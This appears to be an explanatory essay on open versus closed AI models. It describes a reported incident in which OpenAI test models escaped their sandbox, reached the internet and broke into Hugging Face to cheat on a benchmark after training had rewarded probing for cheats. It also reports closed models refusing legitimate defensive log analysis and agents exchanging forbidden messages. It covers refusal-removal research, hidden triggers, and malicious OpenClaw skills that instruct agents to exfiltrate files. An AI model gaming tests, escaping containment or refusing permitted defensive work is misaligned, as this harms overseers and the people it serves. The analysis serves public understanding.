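The maxim holds only if people read the program, understand it, and get their repairs into the copies that others use. Even ordinary software can go unexamined. In 2012 a faulty feature went into OpenSSL, a free program that a large share of websites used to encrypt their connections. Anyone could read the code, but two years passed before anyone reported the fault, which became known as Heartbleed. Every affected website then had to install the repair.

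AI models get even less inspection. Most models on Hugging Face never receive a comment, and the discussions are often about how to use the model.

The second condition is even harder to meet. Suppose a developer wants a program to misbehave whenever it receives a secret three-word phrase. The source code needs a line that checks for the phrase, and a careful reader can find that line. A developer can train a language model to do the same thing, but the behaviour is then spread over many weights, none of which looks suspicious by itself. A reviewer could try every phrase, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, which would take about four years to test at a million a second. Researchers have better methods, such as looking for unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations, but finding nothing does not prove that the model has no hidden trigger.

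Fixes also spread less easily for models than for other software. Update tools can deliver a fix for a program to most of its users, but a corrected open-weight model does not replace the copies people already have, or the quantised, fine-tuned and merged versions they have made from them. A developer could add the difference between the corrected and faulty weights to a derivative, as in task arithmetic, but would then have to test the result again. Many makers of derivatives have moved on to a newer model by then.

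Replacing a closed model for everyone at once is much better for safety if the new version is safer, but it prevents outsiders from testing the old version or repeating experiments they ran on it.

### Research that needed the weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can watch its internal calculations and change them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which studied 13 open models with up to 72 billion weights. As a model reads a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over many harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that separates the two kinds of request.

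They then removed that direction from the models' calculations. For example, if a layer produced just two numbers, (3, 4), and the refusal direction were (0, 1), removing it would leave (3, 0). After the removal, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, while adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones.

So the safety training of all 13 models depended on something surprisingly simple and fragile. Developers need to know this, but attackers can use the same discovery to remove refusals easily.

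Another line of research began with a closed model. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure program code. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers didn't need the weights to discover this, but the service gave them no way to look inside GPT-4o for the cause.

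In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues used only nine very small LoRA adapters to train an open Qwen model with 14 billion weights to misbehave in a similar way. They found a direction in the model's calculations associated with the bad behaviour. Removing this direction also suppressed most of the misbehaviour in other versions trained on different data. This suggests that different kinds of bad training data can produce the same internal change, which a developer could watch for.

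OpenAI's own researchers have published a comparable analysis of the company's models, so closed development allows such work but limits who can do and check it. Anyone with a suitable GPU can repeat the Qwen experiments.

However, the models in these studies are small. Kimi K3 has 200 times as many weights as the Qwen model, and few university groups have the hardware to run it, let alone record its internal calculations. The finished weights also do not show how training shaped the model. O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models to find out how filtering the data affects a model. Projects such as OLMo and Marin help more with such questions because outsiders can study the training itself.

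### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models from OpenAI, a closed laboratory, broke into Hugging Face, the open community's main website. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. While stuck on these tasks, some of the models got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet, where they looked for the answers. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source, broke into its servers and copied some private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

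*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face concluded that the models had been trying to cheat on the test, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

Hugging Face detected the intruder with the help of its AI monitoring, but its staff then had to interpret more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the records to closed models through the providers' services. These models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work. The records were full of real attack commands, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2,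 Z.ai's open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company during this analysis.

Nine days before the attack began, Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, according to The Stack.

Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders can't use tools that refuse to examine an attack or that flag their accounts during one. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argued that the case showed there was no point in limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle freely. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, worried that restrictions meant to make people safer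 may do the opposite. Hugging Face's own conclusion was narrower. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, and added that this was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. This restraint makes its account more believable, because its business depends on open models.

The companies behind the July open letter had claimed that defenders sometimes need a strong model they control, and the incident is an example. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that an open model was the only solution. A closed provider can approve defenders in advance and relax its safeguards for them. OpenAI has such a programme and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. But a company has to be accepted before it needs help, and the provider can later withdraw access.

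Running a model privately also takes hardware that many organisations lack. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a model with 27 billion weights would be good enough for a small firm under attack. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's small desktop machines, at a reasonable price. Testing several models on the same attack records would better show whether a smaller model is good enough.

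Closed models carried out the attack, so critics of open weights can't blame it on an open release, but they can cite other parts of the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Someone running a downloaded model can leave such safeguards out, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable ability soon. OpenAI also shut down the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it, which it could not have done if it had already published the weights.

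However, OpenAI had to notice the problem first. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging forbidden messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, ten days after the attack on Hugging Face began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

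Much of the defence depends little on whether models are open or closed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* considers the attacker's speed and autonomy to be new, but not its methods. It recommends familiar precautions, such as isolating systems that run other people's code and using passwords that expire quickly.

### What closed laboratories let outsiders see

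Hugging Face could reconstruct what had happened on its own servers, but only OpenAI had records of how the models had behaved in training. Those records showed that one model had increasingly probed its test systems for ways to cheat, and that training had rewarded it for doing so. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model, which was often all outsiders got, could not have caught this. People who download open weights have the same problem, because they too receive only the finished model.

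Outsiders can study a closed laboratory's training only if the laboratory gives them access. Before the intrusion, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Afterwards, OpenAI allowed two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

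In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that matters for safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators who see the secret material can publish their conclusions instead.

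A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares three of the arrangements, using details from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Size or length | Access | Limits on publication |
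|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, but no customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information |
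| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and past records | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish no results on internal-only models |

METR has the best terms of the three. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters, in the article NDTV carried, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more flexible late in the negotiations. Hugging Face is also in talks with Anthropic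 about becoming an evaluator.

OpenAI's other two arrangements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run, and the company Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no evaluator can read the internal chat system and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

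OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi welcomes the four projects but notes that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like". It is taking no payment from OpenAI, will report which of its requests the company refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain its own limits as essential. Readers will therefore know roughly how much information the evaluators could not see, but they will not know what that information was.

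An evaluator at a closed laboratory can study things that open weights do not reveal, including unreleased models, training records and the company's own monitoring. Sceptics can rerun tests on open-weight models, but a closed laboratory chooses its evaluators, and everyone else has to trust their findings. Readers of METR's October assessment of Anthropic, for instance, could not see most of the key evidence.

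Lawsuits may force companies to disclose more than voluntary agreements do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over documents, which none of the evaluators can do.

### Malicious uploads

The open community also has to protect itself from its own contributors, because anyone can upload files to Hugging Face. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's servers through a malicious data set. Willison suspected that it relied on an old version of *datasets*, Hugging Face's public program for loading data. Old versions could run code supplied by the uploader, an option Hugging Face removed in July 2025. If he was right, a fix had existed for a year but did not protect Hugging Face's own servers. OpenAI's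 later timeline instead lists two previously unknown flaws, for which there would have been no fix to install.

Hugging Face closed the routes the models had used and rebuilt the affected machines. Because the attack had spread over a weekend, the company also changed its alarms to reach someone within minutes on any day. It found no sign of tampering with public models or with the software it publishes. Tampering could have done widespread damage, since so many people download models from this one site.

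Most malicious uploads target the people who download them. Many older model files use a Python format called pickle, which can contain commands that run as soon as someone opens the file. Hugging Face introduced a safer format, safetensors, which stores only numbers and a description of them. But a repository that uses safetensors can still contain ordinary programs, which users often run without reading.

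In early May 2026, somebody uploaded a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool to Hugging Face, copying the original description word for word. Martinez (2026) reports in *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter on Hugging Face* that it became the site's top trending model within 18 hours and had about 244,000 downloads before the security firm HiddenLayer exposed it. The repository included a short Python program that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers.

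The number of victims was probably much lower than the number of downloads, because the program ran only on Windows and attackers can inflate download counts with scripts. Still, the case is awkward for the many-eyes argument. The malicious part was code, which people can read more easily than weights, and the repository had more visitors than almost any other on the site. Its popularity seems to have persuaded people to trust it instead of checking it. The argument's defenders can reply that HiddenLayer was an outsider and could expose the fake because the files were public.

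### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that lets a language model read a user's messages, run commands on the user's computer and use add-ons called skills. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version, which had a different name, in November 2025. By the end of January 2026 it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. Very few projects have grown so fast. Thousands of people gave the program access to their email and files before security researchers had examined it closely.

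Researchers then quickly found serious flaws. Mav Levin of the security firm depthfirst discovered that an attacker could take over someone's OpenClaw if that person clicked on a single malicious link, because the program accepted the address of a control server from the link and sent its secret access key there. A version released around 30 January fixed this, a few days before the details became widely known. Much as Raymond predicted, a stranger read the code, understood the fault and got it repaired, although owners still had to install the new version.

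The skills were a bigger problem. Early on, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish one on ClawHub, the project's public collection. At the start of February the firm Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills there and found that 341, about 12 per cent, were malicious. Most of these came with instructions to first install another program, which stole users' passwords. Steinberger added a reporting system that hid any skill reported by more than three people. About a week after Koi's findings, the project also began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for known malicious software.

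These repairs took days, which is fast for a volunteer project. But reporting works only after somebody has recognised the danger, and a scanner for malicious programs may miss a skill that contains no program. An attacker can write the skill as plain English instructions for the agent to send its owner's files to a stranger.
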